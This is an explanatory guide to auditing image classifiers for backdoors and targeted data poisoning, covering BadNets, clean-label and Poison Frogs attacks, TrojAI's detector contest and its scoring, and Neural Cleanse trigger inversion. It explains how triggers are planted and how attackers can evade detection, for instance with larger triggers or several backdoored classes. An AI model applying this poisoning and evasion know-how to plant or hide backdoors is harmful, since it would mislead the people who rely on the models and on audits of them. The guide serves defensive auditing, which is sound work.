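# Auditing trained classifiers for backdoors and targeted poisoning

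## What an auditor of a trained classifier looks for

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to do this from labelled examples, so anyone who can tamper with the examples can change how the classifier behaves. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with them so that a particular feature of the input, the trigger, activates behaviour that otherwise stays hidden. An auditor receives the finished classifier from someone else and has to judge whether this happened.

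The usual example of a backdoor is the road-sign classifier in *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which finds traffic signs in road photographs and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. The researchers copied some of the training images of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note to each copy, and labelled the copies as speed-limit signs. The trained network handled ordinary signs about as well as one trained on unaltered data, but it classified 90.3% of stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence, so a self-driving car that relied on this network might not stop.

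### From picture to class

The first layer of a neural network multiplies the pixel values by numbers called weights, adds numbers called biases and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function. Later layers do the same with the results. The last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit. Softmax then raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives positive scores that add up to one. The network's answer is the class with the highest score.

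Suppose a plain stop sign yields logits of 4 for stop, 1 for speed limit and 0 for warning. The scores are about 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. If adding a yellow square raises the speed-limit logit to 7 and leaves the others unchanged, speed limit scores 0.95 and stop falls to 0.05. A backdoor only has to raise one class's logit above the rest whenever the trigger is present.

The training program goes through the labelled examples and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures how far the scores are from the labels. This procedure does not check whether the labels are true. The poisoned stop signs look like the others apart from the square, but they have a different label. Barni, Kallas and Tondi explain in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption* (2019) that a network can tell such examples apart only by the added pattern, so it learns to rely on that pattern.

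### How the poison gets in

Gu and colleagues considered two attackers. One is a contractor, such as a cloud service, that receives a customer's images and network design and sends back trained weights. The contractor can add poisoned images, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. The other attacker publishes a trained network in an online repository, and users download it and adapt it to their own tasks. A backdoor can survive that adaptation. After Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of a poisoned network to classify Swedish road signs, it classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. A network without a backdoor, adapted in the same way, classified 70.2% of signs with the trigger correctly.

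An outsider can poison a classifier by supplying only some of its training images. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2019) notes that developers collect images from as many sources as they can, and that some of those sources may be attackers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes a cheap way to do this. Parts of some large public image sets are hosted on web domains whose registration lapses, and whoever buys such a domain could swap in altered pictures.

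An auditor should expect most models to be clean. Reese and colleagues report that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that trials of TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories found no coordinated attack, though they warn against taking this as a guarantee of safety. Real poisoning attacks have occurred, and the US standards institute, NIST (2025), lists attacks on Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. In each case the attackers fed bad data to a system that kept learning after its release, and none of these systems was an image classifier.

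### The parts of an attack

In the road-sign example, the yellow square is the trigger. Stop signs are the source class, the true class of the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified, and speed-limit signs are the target class, the class that the attacker wants the classifier to output. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, defines two ratios that describe an attack. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that have been altered. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that activate the backdoor. For the yellow square, it was 90.3%.

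Almost anything can serve as a trigger. In *Revealing Perceptible Backdoors in DNNs, Without the Training Set* (2019), Xiang, Miller and colleagues pasted a tennis ball into a picture of a chihuahua and labelled the picture as an Abyssinian cat. Other attacks add a perturbation too faint for people to see. The trigger should be rare in normal use, or users will come across it by accident. It can also be an ordinary object that appears only when the attacker wants it to. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024), a notice from IARPA, the agency that ran TrojAI, describes a classifier that separates soldiers from civilians by their fatigues. An attacker has trained it to treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian.

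The attacker may want the trigger to work on one source class or on all of them. To confine it to one class, TrojAI's testers also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, so that the network could not learn to predict the target class from the trigger alone. Without such a precaution, the trigger can also work on classes the attacker never chose, which Xiang and colleagues call "collateral damage". They therefore designed their detector to work without any assumption about the number of source classes.

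### Why accuracy on clean images is no help

The obvious check for a customer is to test the model on images held out from training and accept it if its accuracy is high enough. Gu and colleagues assumed that the customer would do this. On clean images, their honest network averaged 90.0%, the network with the yellow-square trigger 89.3%, and a third network, with a picture of a flower as its trigger, 90.2%. The held-out images contain no triggers, so they don't test the hidden behaviour, and the attacker has good reason to keep accuracy on ordinary images high.

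The averages hide some damage. Accuracy on speed-limit signs without a trigger fell from 88.3% in the clean network to 82.9% in the one backdoored with a yellow square, and to 76.3% in another whose trigger was a picture of a bomb. Someone who had the clean network might have noticed the drop, but an auditor rarely has one to compare against, and many clean classifiers are weak on one class. Reese and colleagues make the same point about detection in general, that a network that keeps getting one category wrong may contain a backdoor or may just be badly trained.

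### False labels and true ones

The attack on stop signs is a dirty-label attack, because the poisoned examples carry false labels. *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020) describes it as needing just a few extra stop signs with yellow squares. However, anyone who looks through the training set may spot a stop sign labelled as a speed limit. A clean-label attack avoids this risk. The attacker would put the yellow square on genuine speed-limit signs and leave their labels unchanged, so that the network learns to treat the square as evidence for that class. Later, the attacker would put the square on a stop sign to make the network classify it as a speed-limit sign.

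Barni and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on 16 classes of German traffic signs. They added a faint wave pattern to 20% of the training images of the 50 km/h sign. The trained network still classified clean signs well, but adding the pattern made it mistake signs from several other classes for the 50 km/h sign, most readily other speed limits. In many cases, the attack needed a stronger pattern than the one used in training.

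The attack is harder when poisoned images keep their true labels, because a network can already recognise a speed-limit sign by its numerals without using the square. If too few images carry the square, the network doesn't learn to use it, but if too many do, the network depends on it and fails on clean signs. In a companion test on handwritten digits, Barni and colleagues found that success dropped quickly when they altered less than 20% of the target class, and they contrast this with 1 to 4% for dirty-label attacks. Comparing poisoning rates requires knowing what each is a share of. Each traffic-sign class had about 1,000 of the 16,000 training images, so 20% of one class is only a little over 1% of the whole set. The choice of target class also mattered. With 20% of the target digit's images altered and the trigger at its training strength, the attack success rate was 77% when the target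 was "2" and 23% when it was "4".

NIST regards clean-label poisoning as a more realistic threat than dirty-label poisoning, since attackers can often supply data that somebody else will label. But Abad and colleagues found that the vast majority of the defences they reviewed had been tested only against dirty-label attacks, so a detector's good results may be weak evidence that it can catch clean-label ones.

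### Poisoning a single picture

Targeted poisoning does without a trigger. The attacker picks one input, say a photograph of the stop sign at a certain junction, and corrupts the training data so that the model will misclassify that photograph exactly as it stands. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, showed how to do this with true labels. Applied to road signs, their method starts from a harmless picture b of a speed-limit sign and searches for the picture x that minimises

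‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the chosen photograph, and f gives the values the network computes just before its final layer. The first term draws x towards t in this internal representation. The second keeps x looking like the harmless picture to a human, and β sets the balance between the two terms. A human labeller will correctly label x as a speed-limit sign. Training on that label shifts the network's boundary between the classes until x lies on the speed-limit side. Because the chosen photograph has almost the same internal representation as x, it can end up on that side too.

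Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a network that distinguished dogs from fish, retraining only its last layer. The attack succeeded with one poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points. This setting was easy, as they acknowledge, because the layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it could fit any example it was trained on. When they retrained every layer of another network, the attack took about 50 poisoned images and succeeded at most 60% of the time.

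When a poisoning attack targets a single input, its success rate can be measured across repeated training runs. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained networks eight times from different random starting weights and counted the share of runs in which the network put the chosen input in the attacker's class. Zhu, Ning and colleagues point out that detectors that reconstruct a backdoor trigger fail against these attacks, because the attacker hasn't planted one. A model that passes such a detector may still misclassify the attacker's chosen input.

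### Three questions about one model

An auditor may want to know whether someone poisoned the model, which class the attacker targeted, or how easily someone could poison it. A detector often addresses only one of these questions.

An auditor has to infer from the model alone whether someone poisoned it. Xiang and colleagues recommend discarding a model that fails the test and getting another from a more trustworthy source. That is wasteful if the alarm is false, which can happen because some models that nobody attacked have natural backdoors, weaknesses that behave much like planted triggers. False alarms are a bigger problem when poisoning is rare. If one model in 1,000 were poisoned, a detector that caught every poisoned model and wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones would raise about 50 false alarms for each real find.

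Knowing the target class is useful when there is no replacement for the classifier. Xiang and colleagues observe that a user could still trust decisions about classes that play no part in the attack. The owner of the road-sign network, for example, might keep using it for warning signs. A good guess at the target class before the audit also saves work, because a detector that examines every pair of source and target class has 6 pairs to try with three classes and 999,000 with a thousand. A class hint is information or a guess about which classes an attacker probably targeted, and it can mislead the auditor if the attacker chose differently.

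It is useful to assess how easily someone could poison a model, even if nobody has. Xu and colleagues found that some pictures are much easier targets for poisoning than others, and that a defender can estimate which ones from clean models, without running an attack. Defenders have reason to protect these pictures, but their vulnerability is not evidence that anyone has attacked them.

### What the auditor has to work with

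The answers depend on what the auditor has access to. An auditor with the weights can compute how each class score would change if any pixel changed, and can search for triggers efficiently. Without the weights, an auditor can only submit images and examine the outputs. Abad and colleagues call full access to the model, its training procedure and its data "white-box", access to only inputs and outputs "black-box", and everything in between "gray-box".

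Most methods also need some clean images with known classes. This is a modest requirement. For example, Xiang and colleagues describe two separate databases of dog breeds, one that the supplier trained on and one that the auditor can use for testing. The clean set is usually too small to train a replacement classifier. If it were large enough, the user could train one and skip the audit.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can expect to have reference models, which are other models known to be clean or poisoned. TrojAI gave its contestants hundreds of them in many rounds, but Xiang and colleagues consider such labelled examples unrealistic in practice. An auditor who knows the task well enough can make them. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical consumer authority that orders a model from a training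 service, as a mystery shopper would. The authority supplies the training data and knows the training recipe, so it can train its own reference models, fewer than 30 of them, and compare the service's model with them. It still does not see what data the service actually used.

An auditor who had the training data could look for the poisoned examples directly, but usually only the finished model is available. Companies buy classifiers from vendors or adapt networks from public repositories, and the training data may contain personal information that the supplier cannot pass on. Xiang and colleagues also mention old systems whose training data nobody can find any more, and classifiers in phone apps, whose millions of users never had the data. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of the defences they reviewed start from the trained model. They regard this as the worst position for a defender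 because the attack has already succeeded by then. They think the field neglects the earlier stages, where defences work better, but a buyer often has no say in those stages.

Two families of methods start from the finished model. Trigger inversion uses optimisation to search for an input change that would act as a trigger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters without running the model.

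## TrojAI: scoring detectors on collections of models

Testing whether trigger inversion or weight analysis works requires models whose history is known. TrojAI ran such tests for several years on thousands of models. IARPA presented the programme to possible contractors in February 2019, and work began in 2020. IARPA's web page, *TrojAI*, lists four lead contractors that built detectors (Arm, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International) and four institutions that tested them. One of the testers, NIST, ran the contest between detectors. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of model and to the removal of backdoors, and the final report followed in January 2026.

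Reese and colleagues report that the testers produced 19,264 models for the contest, about half of them with backdoors. Each round of the contest had its own model collection and public leaderboard, and researchers outside the programme could also enter. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered text, malware detection, game-playing agents and language models.

### How NIST built a round

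NIST's *image-classification-aug2020* documents the second round. For each model, NIST chose one of 22 network architectures and a number of classes between 5 and 25. The classes were invented traffic signs, which a program tilted, rotated, rescaled and pasted onto photographs of roads. The program also added rain or fog to some of the pictures. Every released model classified more than 99% of such pictures correctly.

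NIST used a dirty-label attack to put a backdoor in half of the models. Poisoned pictures made up between 1% and 50% of the target class. Some triggers were polygons with 3 to 12 sides, in a random colour, stuck onto the sign. Others were Instagram-style filters that changed the colours of the whole picture. Filters are awkward for trigger inversion because many such methods look for a compact patch, as Reese and colleagues point out. Depending on the model, the trigger worked on one source class, two or all of them.

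The testers trained each early image model from scratch, with its own random starting weights. Adapting copies of one pre-trained network would have been faster, but the copies would have had similar weights. That would have made weight analysis much easier, because a detector could subtract the original network's weights and examine the difference.

The first three rounds grew step by step:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
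|---|---|---|---|
| Training models | 1,000 | 1,104 | 1,008 |
| Test models | 100 | 144 | 288 |
| Holdout models | 100 | 144 | 288 |
| Classes per model | 5 | 5 to 25 | 5 to 25 |
| Architectures | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| Triggers | Polygons | Polygons or filters | Polygons or filters |
| Adversarial training | No | No | Yes |

NIST systematically varied some of these features to learn what makes a backdoor hard to find. In Round 1 it varied the architecture, the trigger size and the share of poisoned images. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, none of the three correlated strongly with the detectors' scores. In Round 2 it instead varied the number of classes, the trigger type and the number of source classes.

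Kulp-McDowall (2020), in *Round 3 is Now Live!*, attributed the early end of Round 2 to the progress teams had made and to concerns over false positives, which are clean models that a detector flags as poisoned. A small, carefully calculated change to a picture can fool many clean networks, and a detector that finds such a change may mistake it for a trigger. For Round 3, NIST therefore added adversarial training, in which a network also learns from pictures altered to fool it. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* describes two methods, at three strengths. Adversarial training makes clean networks harder to fool, so a planted trigger should stand out more. Even so, false positives remained a problem throughout the programme.

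The attacks became subtler in Round 4. TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) announced models with several triggers and triggers that work only under certain conditions. For example, a polygon might work only if it is red, or only at the bottom left of the sign. Models in the programme had up to four triggers each.

A collection also depends on which models its makers leave out. Reese and colleagues count 28,235 leftover models, more than the contest used. Some were spares, and others, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, missed the required accuracy or attack success rate. Kristopher Reese, who managed the programme, estimated in SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’* that the attack success rate in some of the released models was 90 to 95%. Because of these requirements, a high TrojAI score is evidence that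 a detector can find strong backdoors in accurate models. An attacker who accepts a success rate of one in three might leave a backdoor that is harder to detect.

### Testing on models that contestants never see

NIST split each round's models into training, test and holdout sets. It published the training set with labels showing which models were poisoned, so that teams could build detectors and, if they wished, train them on these labelled models. It kept the other two sets on its own machines. In later rounds the testers published fewer training models, in some cases one clean and one poisoned, because an auditor outside a contest may have few examples or none.

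Each team packs its detector and the software it needs into a single file, called a container, and uploads it to Google Drive. NIST's server checks for new containers about every ten minutes. It copies each one to a virtual machine with its own graphics processor and cuts off the machine's network connection. The detector then examines each test model and returns an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the model is poisoned. The server compares these estimates with the truth and posts the scores on the leaderboard. Teams can use a smaller server, which has two of the published models, to check that their software runs.

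Detectors must also finish within a time limit. Kulp-McDowall raised the limit from 24 to 36 hours for Round 3, but the test set doubled from 144 models to 288, so the average time allowed per model fell from ten minutes to seven and a half. A detector that tries every pair of source and target class can easily exceed that on a model with 25 classes, which has 600 pairs.

The testers kept the test models secret. Reese and colleagues decided against sending them out and asking for answers because researchers might have inspected difficult models by hand, and the programme's aim was software that works unattended. Teams could still overfit to the secret models, because they could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, see its score, adjust it and try again. After enough attempts, a detector may suit those particular models without being any better at finding backdoors.

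The holdout set guards against this. Teams got no regular scores on it, so a detector that does much worse on the holdout models than on the test models was probably tuned to the test models. But NIST made both sets by the same recipe as the training set, so a detector that relies on a peculiarity of that recipe will do well on all three. NIST's *Results*, the guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to that dataset and do not measure a detector's general quality. Later tests across rounds showed that this limitation is important.

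### Scoring six invented models

Suppose two detectors, A and B, have examined a collection of six models, three poisoned and three clean. The table gives each detector's estimate of the probability that each model is poisoned, and the loss, which measures how far that estimate is from the truth.

| Model | Truth | A's estimate | A's loss | B's estimate | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Poisoned | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
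| 2 | Poisoned | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Poisoned | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| 4 | Clean | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 3.22 |
| 5 | Clean | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.95 | 3.00 |
| 6 | Clean | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 2.30 |
| Average | | | 0.41 | | 1.43 |

An auditor has to choose a threshold to turn the estimates into decisions. If the auditor uses detector A and flags every model that scores at least 0.5, models 1, 2 and 4 are flagged. The true positive rate is the share of poisoned models that are flagged, here two of the three (67%). The false positive rate is the share of clean models that are flagged, here one of the three (33%).

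Both rates change with the threshold. At 0.3, A catches all three poisoned models and still flags one clean model. At 0.7, it catches two and flags no clean models. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve.

An easier way to compute the AUC is to count pairs, because the AUC equals the chance that a random poisoned model scores higher than a random clean one. Three poisoned and three clean models make nine pairs. Models 1 and 2 each score above all three clean models, and model 3 scores above models 5 and 6 but below model 4, so eight of the nine pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair, so a detector that gives every model the same score has an AUC of 0.5.

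Cross-entropy is the average of the losses. If a detector gives a model the probability p of being poisoned, the loss is

−ln(p) if the model is poisoned, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean.

A detector's loss on each model depends on the probability it assigned to the correct label. For model 1, detector A assigned the correct label a probability of 0.9, so its loss was 0.11. For model 4, which is clean, it assigned the correct label only 0.4, so its loss was 0.92. Detector A's cross-entropy is its average loss over the six models, which is 0.41, and lower is better.

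A detector with no information can assign every model a 0.5 probability of being poisoned. Its loss is then −ln(0.5), or 0.693, on each model, poisoned or clean, so its cross-entropy is 0.693 on any collection. A detector with a higher cross-entropy does worse than this constant guess.

### Good ranking and bad calibration

Detector B ranks all three poisoned models above all three clean ones, so its AUC is 1. Yet its cross-entropy is 1.43, about twice that of answering 0.5 every time, because it gave each clean model a probability of at least 0.9 of being poisoned. B is badly calibrated. A detector is well calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies. For example, about 80% of the models to which it gives 0.8 should be poisoned.

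TrojAI first ranked detectors by cross-entropy. The threshold for beating Round 1 was 0.3465, half the score of a detector that always answers 0.5. A detector that gave every poisoned model 0.71 and every clean one 0.29 would just have met it. NIST then took the containers that had met the threshold on the test set and ran them on the holdout set. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) gives the results. The best entry, from the team IceTorch, had a cross-entropy of 0.22 and an AUC of 0.97, and the team Perspecta achieved 0.28 and 0.92. Two other teams, trojaicy and Cassandra-XF, missed the threshold with cross-entropies of 0.40 and 0.41, about as good as the invented detector A.

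NIST concluded that the contestants as a group had not overfitted the test set, since several entries had passed again. The evidence is weaker for any single team, because the 95% margins on these scores were around 0.1. Only IceTorch was clearly below the passing threshold, and neither of the teams that missed it was clearly above. We should expect teams to do somewhat worse on a retest anyway, because a team that tries several versions and keeps the best one has probably had some luck on the test models.

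Cross-entropy loss rises steeply when a detector is confident and wrong. A detector that assigns a clean model a 0.9 probability of being poisoned has a loss of 2.3, and one that assigns it 0.999 has a loss of 6.9, although an auditor with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the model in both cases. Reese and colleagues report that the early detectors often classified models correctly at that threshold but were poorly calibrated, and that teams spent a lot of time adjusting the probabilities. The teams learned to clip them to a range such as 0.05 to 0.95, which limits the loss on any model to 3.0. Clipping improves the score but doesn't help the detector tell poisoned models from clean ones.

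Wrong labels can also substantially worsen a good detector's score. After Round 1 opened, NIST discovered that four models labeled as poisoned had no trigger because of a software bug. Two of them were among the 100 test models. A detector that correctly gave both only a 1% chance of being poisoned would have incurred a loss of 4.6 on each, raising its average loss by 0.09, about a quarter of the Round 1 bar.

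The programme eventually made AUC its main measure because AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on their calibration. This works for comparing detectors, but an auditor with a single model has no other models to rank it against. If detector B gives that model a score of 0.95, the auditor needs to know that B routinely gives clean models similar scores. Finding this out requires clean reference models similar enough to the audited model for their scores to be comparable. Two detectors with the same AUC can also perform differently at low false-alarm rates, which matter most to an auditor.

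### When poisoned models are rare

Half of the models in TrojAI's image rounds were poisoned. An auditor should expect a far smaller share elsewhere, so a flag from a detector with the same error rates is less likely to be correct there.

Take a detector that flags 90% of poisoned models and 10% of clean ones, and run it on 1,000 models. If 500 are poisoned, it flags 450 of them, along with 50 of the 500 clean models. Of its 500 flags, 450 are right, or 90%. If only 10 of the 1,000 are poisoned, it flags 9 of them and 99 of the 990 clean models. Now 9 of its 108 flags are right, which is about 8%. In general, if a share r of models is poisoned, the chance that a flagged model really is poisoned is

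r × TPR / (r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Neither rate changed between the two cases, and the AUC would not have changed either.

Calibration suffers from the same problem. Suppose a detector is well calibrated on a collection in which half the models are poisoned, and it gives a model a score of 0.9. The odds are then nine to one that the model is poisoned. If only one model in a hundred is poisoned, the prior odds are 99 to one against poisoning, and the same evidence gives a probability of about 8% again, not the 90% an auditor might read from the score.

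A flag is not proof of an attack, but it can still be useful when poisoned models are rare. Here it raises the probability that a model is poisoned from 1% to 8%, which may justify examining the model more closely, or replacing it if that is cheap. A pass lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.1%, because only one of the 892 models that the detector did not flag is poisoned.

If one model in a hundred is poisoned, a detector that catches 90% of poisoned models needs a false positive rate of about 0.9% for half of its flags to be right. Published rates can be much higher. In the tests for *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a detector falsely flagged 12 of 48 clean image classifiers, or 25%. With one model in a hundred poisoned, only about 4% of such a detector's flags would be right, even if it caught every poisoned model. The false positive rate was 41.7% for classifiers with ten classes and 8.3%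 for those with more, so the overall rate depends on the mix of classifiers tested.

### How much a small collection can show

The true and false positive rates in such calculations are estimates from a limited number of models. If a detector catches 9 out of 10 poisoned models, its true positive rate on other models made the same way might be 90%, but it might also be much lower.

The textbook margin of error for a share p measured on n cases is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For 9 out of 10 it is 19 percentage points, which gives a range from 71% to 109%. No detector can catch 109% of poisoned models. For 10 out of 10 the formula gives a margin of zero, as if ten successes proved that the detector never fails. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that this formula also tends to understate the uncertainty in small samples. They wrote about tests of language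 models, but the arithmetic is the same for detectors. For simple success counts, one of the methods they recommend is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence.

The Wilson interval contains every true detection rate that could plausibly have produced the observed result. If the true rate were 60%, the share caught in samples of ten would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/10), or about 15.5 points. The observed 90% is 30 points higher, which is 1.94 standard errors and just inside the limit of 1.96. So 60% is about the lowest rate that fits, and the highest is about 98%. Catching nine of ten poisoned models is therefore compatible with both an excellent detector and one that misses two in five.

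Collections of this size are common in research on backdoors. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025), for example, trained 10 clean and 10 backdoored models for each dataset and ran every detector five times on each model. The repeats show how much a detector's result varies on the same model, but 50 runs on 10 backdoored models still leave considerable doubt about how the detector would do on another one. Comparisons between detectors are uncertain for the same reason. If one detector catches 9 models in 10 and another catches 7, the interval for the second runs from about 40% to 89% and overlaps widely with that of the first.

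Larger collections narrow the interval, but slowly. The Round 2 test set contained 72 poisoned models, and a detector that caught 65 of them, again about 90%, would have an interval from 81% to 95%. Low false positive rates are harder to establish. Flagging none of the test set's 72 clean models would not show that a detector meets the 0.9% requirement, because a detector with a true false positive rate of 4% would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none. Reliably distinguishing 4% from 0.9% requires training several hundred clean models.

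These calculations also assume that the models are independent of one another. Models in a collection often share an architecture, a dataset or a way of inserting the trigger, and a detector that fails on one model is likely to fail on similar ones. Bowyer and colleagues describe the same problem with exam questions about a single passage of text. Ten poisoned models with the same kind of trigger may therefore provide less information than ten independent tests, and the true uncertainty is wider than even the Wilson interval.

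## Neural Cleanse: reconstructing a trigger for every class

An auditor who suspects a backdoor usually knows neither the trigger nor the target class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed searching for a trigger for every class in turn and comparing the results. Suppose a small yellow square makes a classifier label any sign as a speed limit. Getting the classifier to label any sign as a warning should take a much larger change, because nobody has planted a trigger for that class. A class is therefore suspect if an unusually small change is enough to make the classifier assign images to it. The auditor needs the model's weights and some clean images with known classes, but no training data or reference models.

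### Searching for the smallest trigger

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the pattern covers the original image x. The stamped image x′ is, pixel by pixel,

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 0 the original pixel remains, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. A real sticker needs only zeros and ones. The values in between let the auditor use gradient descent, which changes the mask and pattern in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers a loss. For a candidate target class y, the loss is

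ℓ(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) stands for the network's class scores for the stamped image. The first term, ℓ, is again the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the score for class y. In the second term, |m| is the sum of all the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the trigger covers, and λ sets how heavily each pixel is penalised. The search minimises this loss over the clean images by changing m and Δ, while the network's weights stay fixed.

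Without the second term, the search could paint a whole warning sign over every image, which would work on any competent classifier. If λ is too large, the search would find masks too small to fool the classifier. The program therefore adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger still sends more than 99% of the clean images to class y.

If an attacker's trigger sends every image to the target class, a search that finds the smallest mask with that effect will return one no larger than the trigger. The other classes have no such limit, but their masks are not guaranteed to be large. Neural Cleanse assumes that they are much larger, and this has to be true of the particular network being audited.

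### Finding the odd class out

The auditor now has one mask size per class and must decide whether the smallest is suspiciously small. Suppose a search on a ten-class model gave these invented sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 97 | 17 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 61 | 19 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 78 | 2 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 14 | 66 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 105 | 25 | 1.5 |
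| 6 | 90 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 7 | 73 | 7 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 86 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 9 | 68 | 12 | 0.7 |

The median mask size is 80. The median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the ten distances from 80, is 11. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 16.3. As *UMD* (2023) explains, this factor makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the data follow a normal distribution. Each class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by 16.3. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags class 4.

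The mean and standard deviation would work less well here, because one extreme value can shift them a lot but barely changes the median and the MAD. Class 4 pulls the mean down to 75 and raises the standard deviation to 25, so the class lies only 2.4 standard deviations below the mean.

A threshold of 2 can often flag clean models. In a normal distribution, about 2.3% of values lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. If the mask sizes of clean classes followed that distribution, a clean model with ten classes would have about a one-in-five chance of a false alarm. Xiang and colleagues found that lowering the threshold to catch more backdoors flags too many clean classifiers.

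### The experiments of 2019

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored image classifiers and their clean counterparts. They trained four of the backdoored models themselves, to recognise handwritten digits (10 classes), German traffic signs (43) and faces (65 classes in one model and 1,283 in another). In these four, the trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the image, and it worked at least 97% of the time. The other two models recognised faces in 2,622 classes and came from the inventors of the Trojan Attack, in which the attacker designs the trigger to activate particular neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image.

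The anomaly index was above 3 in every backdoored model and below 2 in every clean one. The method also identified the correct target class each time. However, it flagged 23 untargeted classes in the face recognition model with 1,283 classes, and one in a Trojan Attack model. Under a normal distribution, about 29 of 1,283 classes would exceed the threshold by chance, so the 23 false flags are unsurprising, although the clean version of that model produced none.

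These results are now mainly of historical interest. Six successes in six give a Wilson interval from 61% to 100%, and all six attacks used a fixed patch or watermark that worked on every class. The basic idea of trigger inversion lasted, though, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's contest. In the first four image rounds, the best entries that used it had AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, though their searches were more elaborate than the original.

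The reconstructed triggers often differed from the real ones. For the traffic signs, the mask had a size of 14.7, close to the real square's 16 pixels, and appeared in the same corner. But for one Trojan Attack model, the mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger, and appeared elsewhere in the picture. Wang and colleagues explain that the search removes pixels the network doesn't need, and that the Trojan Attack makes a network respond to many patterns besides the intended one. An auditor therefore shouldn't expect the reconstruction to look like the attacker's trigger.

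An inexact trigger can still be used to repair the model. Wang and colleagues stamped the reconstructed triggers on a fifth of a small clean training set, kept the true labels and retrained each network on it for one pass. The real triggers then worked at most 6.7% of the time. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that even random images, used as triggers in such retraining, bring the attack success rate below 30% if the defender knows the target class. But it warns that some newer attacks hide the trigger among features of the source class, so an imprecise search may recover those features instead of the trigger.

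### When the smallest mask doesn't stand out

An attacker can defeat the comparison by using a larger trigger. Wang and colleagues gradually enlarged the white square on traffic signs, and the target class no longer stood out once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the picture. The limit depends on how large a mask the untargeted classes need. It was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the 1,283 faces, since a mask that makes the classifier label every face as one particular person has to be large. Someone would probably notice a white square of that size, but a faint pattern can cover a whole picture without attracting attention.

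The outlier test also works only if most classes have no backdoor. Suppose five of the ten classes in the invented example had backdoors, with masks of 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, while the other five needed 82 to 105. The median would fall to 51 and the scaled MAD would rise to 53, so the smallest mask would have an index of only 0.7. In the traffic-sign model, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 classes had their own triggers. The outlier test failed even though the search had still found small masks for all of those classes and a person looking at the list could have seen two groups.

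With two classes, the test can never flag either one. The median lies halfway between the two mask sizes, so both masks are equally far from it and have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67, whatever their sizes. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) avoids the comparison by scoring each class separately against a fixed threshold.

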